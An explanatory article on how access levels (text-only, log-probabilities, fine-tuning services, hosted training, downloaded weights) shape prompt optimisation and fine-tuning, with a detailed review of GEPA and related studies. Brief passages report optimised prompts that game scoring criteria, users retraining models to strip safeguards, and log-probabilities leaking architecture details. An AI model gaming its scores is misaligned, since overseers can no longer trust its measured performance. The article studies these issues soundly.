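# Prompting or fine-tuning: how the level of access shapes the adaptation of large pretrained models

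## Levels of access to a pretrained model

A large language model is a program that computes which piece of text is likely to come next. A developer pretrains it once on a very large, general body of writing, and others then use it for particular tasks, such as translating contracts or sorting a hospital's post. Adapting the model means making it do one such task well. Prompting does this by changing the text that goes into the model, and fine-tuning does it by changing the model itself through further training. Which method a person can use depends on their access, meaning what they may send to the model, read from it and change in it. Someone with only a chat window can prompt, while someone with a copy of the model and enough hardware can also fine-tune it. Companies sell several levels of access between these two.

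### What the model computes

A model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Its first step is to look up an embedding for each token of the input. An embedding is a vector, a list of numbers; in RoBERTa-large, a model from 2019 that is small by present standards, the list has 1,024 entries. Many layers of arithmetic then transform these vectors, and at the end the model computes one score, a logit $z_i$, for every token $i$ in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

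$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

A program produces text by picking a token according to the model's probabilities for the next token, appending it to the input and running the model again. The text a user sees is therefore only a sample from the distribution the model computes. *Statistical Methods in Generative AI* (2025) writes a generative model as the probability of an output given an input, and treats the text and the probability as separate items that a provider may or may not share.

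The weights are the numbers in this arithmetic that training sets. Llama 3.1 405B, a model from Meta, has 405 billion of them. Training needs a measure of error, the loss, and for text the usual choice is $L(\theta) = -\log p_\theta(y \mid x)$, where $\theta$ stands for the weights, $x$ for the input and $y$ for the right next token. If the model gives the right token a probability of 0.25, the loss is 1.39; at 0.9 it is 0.11. The gradient lists, for every weight, how much the loss changes when that weight changes a little. Taken together these numbers give the direction in which a small change of the weights changes the loss fastest, and a training step moves the weights a short way in the opposite direction:

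$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \nabla_\theta L$$

with $\eta$, the learning rate, fixing the length of the step. To get the gradient, a computer runs the input forward through all the layers and then works backwards through them, using the weights and the intermediate results (the activations). Nobody can do that from the generated text alone.

Prompting changes $x$ and leaves $\theta$ as it is. Full fine-tuning may change every entry of $\theta$. Adapter tuning freezes the old weights and trains only a small number of added ones. The best-known adapter, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), adds the product of two thin matrices to a weight matrix.

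Suppose a hospital wants to sort referral letters from family doctors into urgent, soon and routine. Its clinicians have labelled 500 past letters. It sets aside 100 for testing and uses the other 400 to adapt a model. (With 100 test letters and an accuracy of about 90%, the standard error is three percentage points, so the hospital could not tell apart two methods whose accuracies differ by two points.) How it can use the 400 letters depends on its level of access to the model.

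### From open or closed to degrees of access

Debate about releasing AI models long focused on whether to publish or withhold them. Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*, argued that this question was too narrow, because a developer can also let people use a model in certain ways without giving them a file they can copy. Withholding selected pieces of information is a poor substitute for this kind of controlled access. Microsoft researchers, worried about offensive outputs, published their chatbot DialoGPT without the last piece of code needed to produce text. Users then either got no text or found replacement code online and had the complete chatbot.

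When the model stays on the developer's servers, the developer can vet users, limit the number of queries, watch for misuse and withdraw a capability later. Shevlane calls these use controls. They would achieve little if users could retrain the model to remove its safeguards or build a copy without them, so structured access also includes controls on modification and reproduction. These controls need not ban all modification. Shevlane expected fine-tuning "at arm's length", with the developer vetting the changes, and noted that OpenAI planned to offer fine-tuning for GPT-3. One objection is that structured access concentrates power in the developers. Shevlane replies that governments or independent bodies could set the rules of access, though such institutions barely existed in 2022. Shevlane also argues that a free download lets each user use the model freely but gives them no say in how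 others use it.

A year later, Solaiman (2023) used the release record from 2018 to 2022 to describe six levels of access in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*: fully closed, staged release, hosted access through a web page or similar, access through an API (an interface for programs), downloadable, and fully open. Developers do not always control a model's level of access. Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service, and the weights leaked 12 days later. Some companies now make graded access part of their policy. *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026), a statement by Thinking Machines, an AI company that releases its own models, lists monitored API access, hosted fine-tuning and the vetting of defenders as possible stages before releasing weights publicly.

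### What each level allows

Solaiman's scale describes what a developer releases. A scale for adaptation needs finer divisions, especially for the levels of access between using a model on a web page and downloading it.

At the most restricted level, called black-box access, the user can only send text and read the text the model generates. The provider does not share the weights, the probabilities, or any hidden instructions and filters around the model. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) point out in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that a user with this access cannot study such filters separately from the model. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, compare it to the ordinary use of ChatGPT or Google Search.

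At this level of access, the hospital can write instructions that define "urgent" and put labelled letters before the new one in the prompt, so that the model learns the task from the examples with its weights unchanged (in-context learning). If each letter runs to 600 tokens, all 400 labelled letters come to 240,000 tokens. That is well within the one-million-token limit of Thinking Machines' *Inkling* (2026), but the hospital would have to send the examples again with every letter it sorts. It can also have a program try many wordings of the instructions and keep the one that sorts most of the 400 letters correctly. This requires an API, because the program makes thousands of queries, too many to type by hand.

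Some interfaces return probabilities with the text, usually as logarithms (log-probabilities). This is grey-box access, which means black-box access plus some numbers from inside the model. The provider still keeps the weights and activations. The hospital can use the probabilities to detect progress even when the answer stays wrong. Suppose a new wording of the prompt raises the probability of "urgent" for an urgent letter from 0.30 to 0.45, while "routine" drops from 0.60 to 0.50. The generated word is still most likely "routine", so a count of right answers would probably show no progress, but the loss has fallen from 1.20 to 0.80. The hospital could also send a clinician every letter for which the probability of "urgent" is above, say, 0.1.

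Providers have reasons to limit access to log-probabilities and logits. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) note in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that outsiders can use log-probabilities to work out a model's size and architecture. According to *Adapting in the Dark* (2026), providers hide the raw logits to make model theft harder. Hiding them gives little protection if the provider returns the full set of probabilities, since their logarithms equal the logits up to one added constant. It gives more protection if the provider returns probabilities for only the few most likely tokens.

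An interface might also accept vectors as input. Unlike a text prompt, which can change only by whole tokens, a soft prompt is a sequence of trained vectors placed before the input and can change by any amount. *Black-Box Tuning for Language-Model-as-a-Service* (Sun, Shao and colleagues, 2022) shows how to train a soft prompt without gradients. The user sends it with a batch of texts and receives logits, while the provider keeps the weights and runs the model. With 50 vectors of 1,024 entries, the prompt has 51,200 numbers, and the user can search for good values on a machine without a graphics processor (GPU, the kind of chip that runs large models), with a default limit of 8,000 calls. Despite its name, the method needs grey-box access, and the hospital could try it only if a provider offered an interface that accepts vectors, which ordinary text interfaces do not.

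With a fine-tuning service, the user uploads a file of inputs and desired outputs, perhaps chooses a few settings, and gets the name of an altered model to query like the original. The provider keeps the original weights, the new weights, and the gradients computed during training. The hospital would upload its 400 labeled letters once and afterwards send only the new letter. It doesn't need to know whether the provider trained an adapter or the whole model. However, the provider may stop offering the service, and OpenAI closed its self-serve version to new users in May 2026.

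A hosted training interface gives the user much more control over training. Thinking Machines opened one, Tinker, in October 2025. The user writes the training loop, a short program that can run on a laptop, according to the University of Virginia's *A Lesson Module for Graduate AI Agents Course*. Thinking Machines' *One Year of Tinker* (2026) shows four functions that connect the loop to the company's GPUs. The loop calls `forward_backward` to send a batch of examples and a loss function, and the provider computes the gradients. `optim_step` then updates the weights, `sample` generates text from the altered model, and `save_state` stores the result. The user gets back the loss and other outputs, including gradients, according to the reference page for Thinking Machines' *TrainingClient*.

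Users can also write their own loss function over the log-probabilities. For the hospital, missing an urgent letter is much worse than moving a routine one up the queue, so it could penalize the first mistake ten times as heavily. The provider runs the GPUs and holds the model during training. According to the documentation of Thinking Machines' *Tinker*, the service trains only LoRA adapters, and users can download the trained weights. Baseten offers nearly the same calls and also allows downloads. Together AI's *API Reference* includes sessions that train either an adapter or the full weights.

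Finally, the user may download the weights and send the provider nothing. This is white-box access, since anyone with the weights can compute the probabilities, activations and gradients. The provider may still hold back the training data and code, and Solaiman reserves the term "fully open" for systems that include every component. For the hospital, the decisive difference may be confidentiality rather than accuracy. With a local copy, patients' letters can stay in the building, whereas every earlier level involves sending them to another organisation's servers, which the law or the hospital's own rules may forbid. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) adds that a local copy remains the same version for as long as the user wants it.

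The white-, grey- and black-box labels fit the middle of this range badly because they describe how much a person can see. A customer of a fine-tuning service may see only text and yet cause every weight to change. Casper and colleagues count fine-tuning as part of white-box access, and they call access "de facto white-box" when users can run any process on a model through an intermediary but cannot copy its parameters. Usage varies even more across other papers. *Adapting in the Dark* treats softmax probabilities as black-box output, while *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) uses "grey-box" to refer to the logs, system prompts and tool records of a firm that deploys someone else's model. Comparing two "black-box" methods therefore requires first checking what each one sends and receives.

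### Which method needs which access

| Method | What it changes | Least access that suffices | What further access adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-context examples | The text before the input | Generated text | Probabilities, for setting thresholds |
| Prompt optimisation | The wording of the prompt | Generated text, in practice through an API | Probabilities, for a finer score of each candidate |
| Black-box tuning | A soft prompt | Vectors in, logits or probabilities out | Gradients, which replace the search by trial |
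| LoRA | A small set of added weights | A fine-tuning service that trains adapters | Control of the loss and the training loop |
| Full fine-tuning | Every weight | A service or training interface that offers full-weight training | With downloaded weights, independence from the provider |

The entry for black-box tuning has one exception. Sun and colleagues also tested accuracy as the objective, which requires only the predicted labels from the model. They warn that accuracy is a sparse signal when there are few examples. In either case, the interface has to accept vectors as input.

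### Permission, possession and hardware

People often say fine-tuning requires "gradient access", which covers permission to change the weights, possession of the weights, and hardware that can compute the gradients. A user can have any one of these without the other two.

Thinking Machines' *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026) gives an example of permission to fine-tune a model without access to its weights. On 5 November 2026, the company opened the model, which has 594 billion weights, for fine-tuning on Tinker. Customers could train the model and generate text from the result, but they could not download what they had trained until the company released the weights, which it planned to do the following week, after outside safety tests.

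It is probably more common to have a model's weights but not the hardware to use them. Solaiman and colleagues distinguish a model that is available from one that is accessible, and their figures for Llama 3.1 405B illustrate the difference. Loading the model takes 405 gigabytes of GPU memory at 8-bit precision and at least 810 at its original 16-bit precision. Full fine-tuning takes 3.25 terabytes, about eight bytes per weight. An Nvidia H100 has 80 gigabytes and cost around 25,000 dollars in early 2025, so full fine-tuning would need at least 41 of them, at a total cost of more than a million dollars, not including servers. The first Inkling model, with 975 billion weights, is more than twice as large and also free to download.

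Users who have a copy of a model may still be unable to change it. The licence may forbid changes, and Shevlane lists experimental techniques that make a network so sensitive to changes in its weights that fine-tuning ruins it. More hardware doesn't help if the model is closed. A hospital with a contract for such a model is no better able to fine-tune it with a room full of GPUs than with a single laptop.

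With only 400 letters, the hospital would be unlikely to start with the largest model. Hugging Face's *Welcome Inkling 2 Mini, Cutting-edge Performance for your Local Setup* (2026) presents an open-weight model with about 26 billion weights. At 16 bits each, the weights would take up 52 gigabytes. The released version is more compact, so it could fit on one large GPU. Full fine-tuning at eight bytes per weight would need roughly 208 gigabytes, or at least three such GPUs, which is one reason to try an adapter first. The hospital could also rent the GPUs, but then the letters would leave the building again.

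## Adapting a model through text alone

A user with black-box access can change only the text the model reads, so adapting the model comes down to choosing a string. For the hospital, the best prompt is the one that gets the most letters right:

$$p^* = \arg\max_p \; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mu\big(f(p, x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

Here $f(p, x_i)$ is the model's answer to letter $x_i$ when prompt $p$ precedes it, $y_i$ is the clinicians' label, and $\mu$ is 1 if the answer matches the label and 0 if it doesn't. Without gradients, the user has to write a prompt, try it, and write a better one.

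### Examples and instructions

Solved cases are the simplest thing to put in the prompt. After twenty letters that each end in "urgent", "soon" or "routine", the model will most likely continue a twenty-first with one of those words. The examples convey both the form of the answer and the clinicians' judgement, and it isn't obvious which helps more. *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization* (Melcer, Chen and colleagues, 2025) cites experiments from 2022 and 2023 in which wrong or random examples often worked about as well as correct ones. If the same were true for the hospital, its twenty letters would mostly teach the model to answer in one word, and would teach it little about what "urgent" means there.

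A written instruction states the rule itself. A clinician might write that sudden loss of vision is always urgent, however calm the family doctor sounds, and this covers letters unlike any of the examples. But somebody has to know the rule and be able to put it into words. Instructions usually take less compute than examples because they are shorter. Twenty letters of 600 tokens each add 12,000 tokens to every query, while a page of rules adds perhaps 500.

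Some useful instructions are unrelated to the subject of the question. In chain-of-thought prompting, for example, the user instructs the model to write out its reasoning before it answers, which can raise scores on arithmetic and logic. Newer reasoning models do this without being told to, so the instruction helps them less.

### The optimisation loop

Prompt optimisation automates the testing and rewriting of prompts. *A Cross-Domain Evaluation of Prompting Techniques for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a typical version. The user splits the labelled examples equally into a training set and a validation set, then runs a first prompt on the training set. A language model receives the wrong answers in a meta-prompt, which contains instructions for writing a better prompt, and produces several variants. The variant that performs best on the validation set goes into the next round,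 with at most three rounds in that evaluation. The final score comes from a separate test set.

The hospital could use 200 of its 400 letters to find failures and the other 200 to choose among prompts. It would then test the chosen prompt on the 100 letters it set aside at the start. Every step in the loop uses generated text. The model that writes the prompts can be different from the one that sorts the letters, and is often stronger.

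The earliest automatic methods made variants of a prompt by swapping phrases or by translating it into another language and back. APE (2022) had a language model write candidate instructions and kept those that scored best. OPRO (2023) also showed the model its earlier prompts with their scores. In the same year, Pryzant and colleagues added written criticism of the failures, which they likened to a gradient. TextGrad (2024) extended the idea to systems that chain several model calls, passing criticism of the final answer back through the steps that produced it. MIPROv2, from the same year, searches over examples as well as instructions. It runs the system on training cases, keeps transcripts of successful attempts as possible examples, and has a model propose instructions. At its "heavy" setting, it proposes 18 instructions and 18 sets of examples for each prompt, so a system with two prompts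 has about 105,000 combinations. That is far too many to try one by one, so MIPROv2 uses a statistical model of the scores so far to pick a promising combination to try next.

### How GEPA works

GEPA (Genetic-Pareto) is the baseline that later papers most often try to beat. In *GEPA*, Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025) designed it for systems that make one or more model calls, each with its own prompt. They count how many rollouts it uses, where a rollout is one complete, scored attempt by the system at a task.

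The user supplies a starting prompt, labelled tasks split into a training set and a validation set, and a limit on rollouts. GEPA begins with a pool containing only the starting prompt and scores that prompt on every validation task. In each round, it picks a parent prompt from the pool and runs it on a minibatch of three training tasks. It records the full trace of each attempt, including the model's reasoning and any searches and their results. A feedback function scores the attempt and, where possible, returns text explaining the score. This text might be the compiler's error message for a programming task or, for a misjudged referral, a clinician's note that the third paragraph mentions sudden loss of vision.

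In the next step, called reflection, a language model receives the parent prompt, the three traces, the scores and the feedback, and writes a new version of the prompt. The meta-prompt contains an instruction to include "all niche and domain specific factual information about the task", along with any strategy that seems to generalise. If the system has several prompts, GEPA revises one per round, taking them in turn.

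GEPA then runs the new prompt on the same three tasks and discards it unless it scores higher than its parent did. If the prompt does score higher, GEPA adds it to the pool and runs it on the whole validation set, which had 300 tasks in several of the experiments. When it reaches the limit, GEPA returns the prompt with the highest average score on the validation set.

Always revising the best prompt so far tends to get the search stuck, because every new attempt is a small variation on the same idea. GEPA instead chooses the parent, the prompt to revise next, based on which prompts do best on each validation task. Suppose prompt A sorts letters 1, 2 and 3 correctly, B sorts only 1 and 2, and C sorts only letter 4. B is dropped because A is at least as good on every letter and better on one. The remaining prompts, A and C, form the Pareto front. GEPA picks between them at random, in proportion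 to the number of letters on which each is best, so A has a 75% chance and C has 25%. A search that always revised the prompt with the highest average score would never go back to C, even though only C sorts letter 4 correctly.

Agrawal and colleagues compared three ways of choosing which prompt to revise, keeping the rest of the loop unchanged, on four tasks with Qwen3 8B, a small open-weight model. Always revising the best prompt gained 6.05 points over the starting prompts, keeping the top four gained 5.11, and choosing from the Pareto front gained 12.44.

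GEPA produces readable prompts. One of the test systems answers questions by searching Wikipedia twice, and the starting prompt for its second search only named the input and output fields. GEPA's version for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 Mini explains that the first search often covers only part of what the question asks about, and that the second should look for what is missing. For example, if the first search found the population of a small parish and the question asks about the wider region, the model should search for the region. A person could have written that rule, but only after reading a number of failed searches.

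### GEPA against reinforcement learning

The usual way to improve a model from scores alone is reinforcement learning, which changes the weights. Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization). GRPO makes several attempts at the same problem and gives each an advantage, which measures how far its score $r_i$ lies above or below the group's average:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma_r}$$

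where $\bar r$ is the average score and $\sigma_r$ the standard deviation. The training step then makes the tokens of the better attempts more likely and those of the worse ones less likely. In the main runs each step used 12 attempts at each of four problems, and 500 steps made 24,000 rollouts. These runs trained a LoRA adapter of rank 16, not the whole model. An appendix reports full fine-tuning on a shortened version of one task, HoVer, where the gap to GEPA was about the same.

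Two of the six tasks require the system to find several Wikipedia articles, either to answer a question (HotpotQA) or to check a claim (HoVer). IFBench tests whether the system follows exact constraints on its output. In PUPA, a trusted model rewrites a user's request so that an outside model can help without receiving private details. AIME-2025 and LiveBench-Math consist of mathematics problems. The scores below are percentages on held-out test sets for Qwen3 8B.

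| Task | Starting prompt | GRPO | MIPROv2 | GEPA | Rollouts for GEPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 42.33 | 43.33 | 55.33 | 62.33 | 6,871 |
| IFBench | 36.90 | 35.88 | 36.22 | 38.61 | 3,593 |
| HoVer | 35.33 | 38.67 | 47.33 | 52.33 | 7,051 |
| PUPA | 80.82 | 86.66 | 81.55 | 91.85 | 2,426 |
| AIME-2025 | 27.33 | 38.00 | 20.00 | 32.00 | 1,839 |
| LiveBench-Math | 48.70 | 51.26 | 46.60 | 51.95 | 1,839 |
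| Average | 45.23 | 48.91 | 47.84 | 54.85 | 3,936 |

GEPA scores six points higher than GRPO on average, using about a sixth as many rollouts. The paper's headline figure of 35 times fewer comes from IFBench, where GEPA found its best prompt after 678 rollouts. Nearly all of GEPA's lead comes from HotpotQA and HoVer, the two tasks that involve searching Wikipedia. On IFBench and LiveBench-Math, the two methods score within three points of each other, and the test sets are small enough that the differences could be due to chance. GRPO scored higher on AIME-2025, 38 to 32, but the test has only 30 problems with five attempts at each, so the gap amounts to nine answers.

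The table shows how little GRPO learned. After 24,000 rollouts, it had gained one point on HotpotQA and lost one on IFBench. Agrawal and colleagues tuned GRPO's settings by hand over only a few values, and they note that other projects train with up to hundreds of thousands of rollouts. The comparison is good evidence of what each method can achieve with a limited number of rollouts, but it doesn't show how well GRPO would have done with ten times as many. The rollout count also makes GEPA look somewhat more efficient than it is, because it excludes calls to the model that does the reflecting. On the other hand, GEPA used most of its rollouts for validation and needed only 79 to 737 training rollouts to reach its best prompts.

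GEPA also works on models whose weights users cannot access. On GPT-4.1 Mini it raised the six-task average from 53.03 to 65.22, while MIPROv2 reached 58.67 and TextGrad 59.14. The GEPA runs cost 86 dollars in total. Prompts that GEPA had optimised on Qwen3 8B still added nine points when used unchanged on GPT-4.1 Mini. A variant that merges prompts from two lines of descent scored slightly higher on GPT-4.1 Mini (66.36), but on Qwen3 8B it lowered the IFBench score to 28.23, well below that of the starting prompt.

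### How much a rollout can teach

Why would a few hundred readings of failed attempts do more than thousands of scores? Part of the answer is arithmetic. If an attempt can only succeed or fail, and succeeds with probability $q$, its score carries on average

$$H(q) = -q\log_2 q - (1-q)\log_2(1-q)$$

bits of information. That is one bit when the model succeeds half the time, but only 0.08 bits when it succeeds once in a hundred. GRPO suffers further on hard problems, because a group in which every attempt fails has no differences to learn from, so all its advantages are zero. At a success rate of 1%, a group of 12 attempts fails completely 89% of the time.

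Text feedback can describe what went wrong. On HoVer, for example, GEPA's feedback lists the documents the system found and the ones it still needed. The reflecting model can then use its world knowledge to guess why the search missed them. A single sentence added to the prompt changes every later answer, whereas a gradient step changes the model only slightly. This feedback helps little, however, unless the reflecting model draws the right lesson from it and the task model can follow the resulting instruction.

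*Learning, Fast and Slow* (Tiwari, Sareen and colleagues, 2026), co-written by GEPA's lead author, tested this on the artificial task of finding a path between two points in a network, which the model almost never solved at first. With reinforcement learning alone, scores stayed near zero for about 250 steps. When reinforcement learning alternated with GEPA, scores began to rise around step 50. The text feedback showed where each proposed path broke off, so GEPA could write prompts that let the model solve a few problems, and reinforcement learning could then learn from those first successes.

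They also found where the advantage ends by training weights and prompts together on three tasks, then removing each in turn. On a hard version of HoVer, the trained weights and trained prompt together solved 21.2% of the problems, compared with 11.6% for the trained weights with the original prompt and 10.6% for the trained prompt with the original weights, so both parts mattered about equally. On mathematics the score rose from 20.0% to 47.2%, almost entirely because of the weights. The mathematics model was worse at following instructions than the one used for the other tasks, so this split probably understates what a prompt can do. Their overall view is that optimising prompts cannot typically match changing the weights, which is much more cautious than the title of the GEPA paper, *Reflective Prompt Evolution Can Outperform Reinforcement Learning*.

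Results in games are similar. *When Reasoning Narrows the Move* (2026) applied GEPA to Qwen3 8B at tic-tac-toe. The best prompt improved the model's rating, but the rating was still well below that of one of the reference players. The prompt also made the model's play far more uniform. In 200 games against one opponent, the model followed 96 different sequences of moves before optimisation and 6 afterwards. A prompt can specify which opening to play, but it doesn't make the model better at seeing threats.

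*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) suggests separating three factors in such comparisons: which behaviours a method can produce, how efficiently it searches for them, and how much information its feedback contains. All three differ in the GEPA study. GRPO can reach behaviours that no prompt produces, but it received only scores, while GEPA received explanations. The result therefore favours GEPA with explanations over GRPO without them, and is weaker evidence about whether changing prompts works better than changing weights in general.

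### Attempts to repeat the results

Nobody appears to have rerun the six-task comparison with GRPO. The closest study from an outside group is Chang and Chen's *Naive Prompt Optimization* (2026), a smaller study that tested GEPA, GRPO and a simpler prompt optimiser of their own on interactive games. The two prompt optimisers performed roughly equally well, and GRPO did better on some games less suited to prompting. This fits Agrawal and colleagues' table, where GEPA's lead was largest on tasks with a procedure to explain.

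Other groups have repeated the prompt half of the experiment. Giummarra, Baglieri and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps*, ran the official GEPA code on two recent open-weight models, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3.8-27B. On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, accuracy rose from 85.2% to 90.8% for DeepSeek and from 82.8% to 90.4% for Qwen. On HotpotQA neither model improved, and for Qwen GEPA returned the starting prompt. A difference in setup may explain why this result differs from the GEPA study's. In this version of HotpotQA the model gets ten paragraphs that already include the answer, whereas in the GEPA study it had to search for them, and the optimised prompt gave it instructions for searching.

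Giummarra and colleagues attribute the difference to headroom, the gap between the starting score and the best score any prompt could reach. Nobody can measure headroom directly, but a high starting score suggests that little is left. In a pilot, they started from a prompt already tuned by hand, and GEPA found no improvement.

They also show how easily an optimiser can mistake luck for progress. If it tries $k$ prompts on the same $n$ validation tasks and keeps the best, then even when no prompt is truly better than the first, the winner will appear to gain roughly

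$$\frac{\sigma_\Delta}{\sqrt n}\sqrt{2\ln k}$$

where $\sigma_\Delta$ is the standard deviation of the task-by-task score differences between a new prompt and the first one. For DeepSeek on HotpotQA this came to 3.8 points. GEPA's best prompt had gained 1.3 points on the validation set, and on the test set it lost 0.8. On MATH-500 the expected luck was 3.4 points and the gain 6.0, and this gain carried over to the test. Suppose the hospital compares 20 prompts on 200 letters, and each new prompt changes the result for about one letter in ten. The formula then gives about five points of apparent improvement from luck alone. It runs high (the authors' simulations gave figures at least a quarter lower), but three or four points is still enough to fool someone who doesn't keep a separate test set.

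### When optimisation makes things worse

A poor search can make a prompt worse. Singh (2026), in *MAGE*, compared several optimisers on hard arithmetic word problems, using the small model GPT-4o mini. The plain starting prompt scored 62.4%, and a fixed chain-of-thought prompt written for arithmetic scored 70.0% without any optimisation. Singh's own reflective optimiser, MAGE, ended at 46.4% and a re-implementation of GEPA at 34.0%, both far below where they started. MIPROv2, which started from a program that already included chain-of-thought, fell from 71.1% to 68.9%.

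GEPA's score fell by 28 points, but the set-up was very unfavourable, with only 30 training problems, 50 test problems and three rounds of revision. The original algorithm keeps the starting prompt in the pool and selects it if no other prompt does better on the validation tasks, so a fall this large means that the scores Singh used to choose a prompt were very poor predictors of test performance. The drop for MIPROv2 is much smaller than the spread between runs and may be due to chance. On a second benchmark, of logic puzzles, GEPA neither helped nor hurt. The study's most important result is that, with 30 examples, somebody who knew one good instruction could score 70.0% and beat every reflective method.

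A bad starting prompt can also keep the search from finding a good one. *Reflection in the Dark* (2026) started GEPA with a deliberately defective prompt for school arithmetic, and the search lowered accuracy from 23.81% to 13.50%. Another method, which sometimes restarts from scratch, reached 87.57% from the same prompt, so GEPA ​had missed good prompts that existed.

Prompt optimisation often fails in ordinary use as well. In *Prompt Optimization Is a Coin Flip* (2026), 49% of 72 runs with six methods on Claude Haiku 4.5 scored below a plain prompt without examples, though on one task all six methods helped, by up to 6.8 points. *Do Prompt Optimizers Break Requirements They Are Not Scored On?* (2026), whose analysis was fixed in advance, found that the test score failed to rise in 17 of 54 runs. Thirteen of those were on IFEval, an instruction-following test on which the starting prompt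 already scored about 91%. Scores rose substantially on two question-answering tasks. Whether optimisation helps seems to depend more on the task and the starting prompt than on the optimiser.

### What the optimisers actually learn

TextGrad and related methods follow the analogy with gradients closely. One call asks a model how the answer should change to score better, a second asks how the prompt should change to produce such an answer, and a third rewrites the prompt. If the criticism behaved like a gradient, wrong labels should push the prompt in the wrong direction. Melcer and colleagues tested this by replacing the correct answers in the training data with wrong ones on three tasks (science questions, puzzles about liars and invented arithmetic), using Claude 3.7 Sonnet throughout. They found no significant loss of accuracy on any task. Replacing the three calls with a single request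 to rewrite the prompt also made no clear difference, except on the liar puzzles, where the three calls did better if the optimiser accepted every new prompt without checking it.

Their explanation is that the optimisers mostly pick up general advice that doesn't depend on the right answer to any one question, such as to reason step by step, to avoid concluding "unknown", or to keep the answer within the length limit. The study with the fixed analysis partly supports this. With its starting prompt, 90.4% of HotpotQA answers and 99.5% of answers on a second question set broke the required output format, and optimisation reduced these failures. Giummarra and colleagues likewise trace DeepSeek's gain in mathematics mainly to answers that the scoring program could read, though Qwen's gain came from solving more problems correctly.

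This weakens the gradient analogy more than the case for prompt optimisation. Getting the format right helps, and Melcer and colleagues still saw improvements on most tasks. They ran only five trials of each version that checks new prompts on a validation set, enough to detect only very large effects, and they did not test GEPA. GEPA's prompts for searching Wikipedia contain rules that a model could hardly have found with scrambled feedback. The hospital could check its own prompt by shuffling the labels, running the optimiser again, and seeing whether the new prompt does nearly as well. If it does, the optimiser learned little about urgency in the first run.

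Several later papers question how much of GEPA's complexity is necessary. Chang and Chen's optimiser keeps a single prompt and has a stronger model revise it repeatedly after reading the results. It matched or beat GEPA with fewer rollouts, and its lead grew with the strength of the revising model. *Simplicity is Enough* (2026) reports similar results for an ordinary agent that decides for itself what to test next. The agent stayed competitive with GEPA on public benchmarks with 2.5 to 7.8 times fewer rollouts. On four business tasks with roughly equal numbers of rollouts, it won three, one by 19.3 points, and lost the fourth by 10.1. In *The Optimizer Is the Agent* (2026), another such agent beat GEPA on every task tested with the same number of calls to the task model. In GEPA's original experiments, however, the Pareto front doubled its gain. Chang and Chen suggest that elaborate search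 partly makes up for a weak revising model, which would explain both that gain and the later results.

In *RLPE*, Singhal, Maamari and Tambwekar (2026) trained the model that writes the prompts. They used GRPO to train an open-weight model with 9 billion weights to read ten attempts by another model and write a prompt that fixes the failures. The reward was the other model's accuracy with that prompt. The trained model's prompts beat those of GEPA and TextGrad on two of three benchmarks and came slightly behind them on the third, although both methods used the far larger GPT-5.6 Sol. The model that does the task can stay closed, since the training changes only the prompt writer's weights.

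However a prompt is produced, selecting it by a score favors whatever raises that score. *PrefPO* (Singhal, Tambwekar and Maamari, 2026) found that TextGrad's prompts grew to as much as 14.7 times their original length, and that 34% of the text in MIPROv2's prompts was repetition. A model acting as judge flagged 86% of TextGrad's prompts, and 37% of those from the paper's own method, as gaming the stated criteria instead of meeting them. The hospital's plain count of correct letters could encourage a similar problem. If only 5% of referrals are urgent, a prompt that never answers "urgent" can still be right 95% of the time. The tenfold penalty for missed urgent letters would help here too, and the hospital can apply it with text access alone because it computes the score itself.

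## Using output probabilities and soft prompts without gradients

A prompt optimiser can use output probabilities to detect progress that a count of right answers misses. With only text access, the hospital could estimate these probabilities by sending the same letter repeatedly and counting the answers. It would have to send the letter 84 times to estimate a probability near 0.3 with a standard error of 0.05, whereas with grey-box access it sends the letter once.

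The loss, a finer score than accuracy, helps most with soft prompts because a small change to the prompt changes the loss only slightly. When Sun and colleagues trained soft prompts on 64 examples per class, searches that used the loss clearly beat searches that used accuracy. An interface that returns probabilities and accepts vectors therefore lets users treat prompt writing as a numerical problem in which they lack only the gradient.

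### Why the search slows down

Suppose a soft prompt has $D$ numbers. The gradient $g$ would show the steepest way down, but a user without it has to try some random direction $u$ of length one. If the loss curves equally in all directions, with curvature $c$, the best possible step along $u$ lowers it by $(g \cdot u)^2 / 2c$. In a space with many dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to the gradient, so this is usually tiny. Averaged over all directions it comes to

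$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{(g \cdot u)^2}{2c}\right] = \frac{1}{D} \cdot \frac{\lVert g \rVert^2}{2c}$$

and the last factor is the improvement from the best step along the gradient itself. With 51,200 numbers, a random step achieves on average 1/51,200 of what a gradient step would. Real losses curve unevenly and good search methods learn from earlier trials, so the formula is only a guide. Measuring the gradient by changing one number at a time is no way out, because it takes 51,201 calls for a single step.

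### Black-Box Tuning

Black-Box Tuning gets round this by searching over only 500 numbers. It looks for

$$z^* = \arg\min_z \; L\big(f(Az + p_0;\, X),\, Y\big)$$

where $X$ is the batch of training texts, $Y$ their labels and $f$ the model behind the interface. The vector $z$ holds the 500 numbers. $A$ is a matrix of random numbers, drawn once and then fixed, that turns $z$ into a change to all 51,200 entries of the soft prompt. The starting prompt $p_0$ consists of the embeddings of 50 random tokens.

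Whether a random slice of the space contains a good prompt depends on how many good prompts there are. In a room, a random line will almost certainly miss a given point, but it will usually cross a given plane if the line is long enough. Similarly, if good prompts fill a region with enough dimensions, a random slice with a few hundred dimensions can cross it. A problem's intrinsic dimension is the smallest number of dimensions that still allows a satisfactory solution, and it seems to be low for pretrained models. Sun and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment in which training a few hundred numbers, spread over all of RoBERTa's weights by a random projection, reached 90% of the performance of full fine-tuning. That experiment used gradients and changed weights, so it supports a search over prompts only indirectly.

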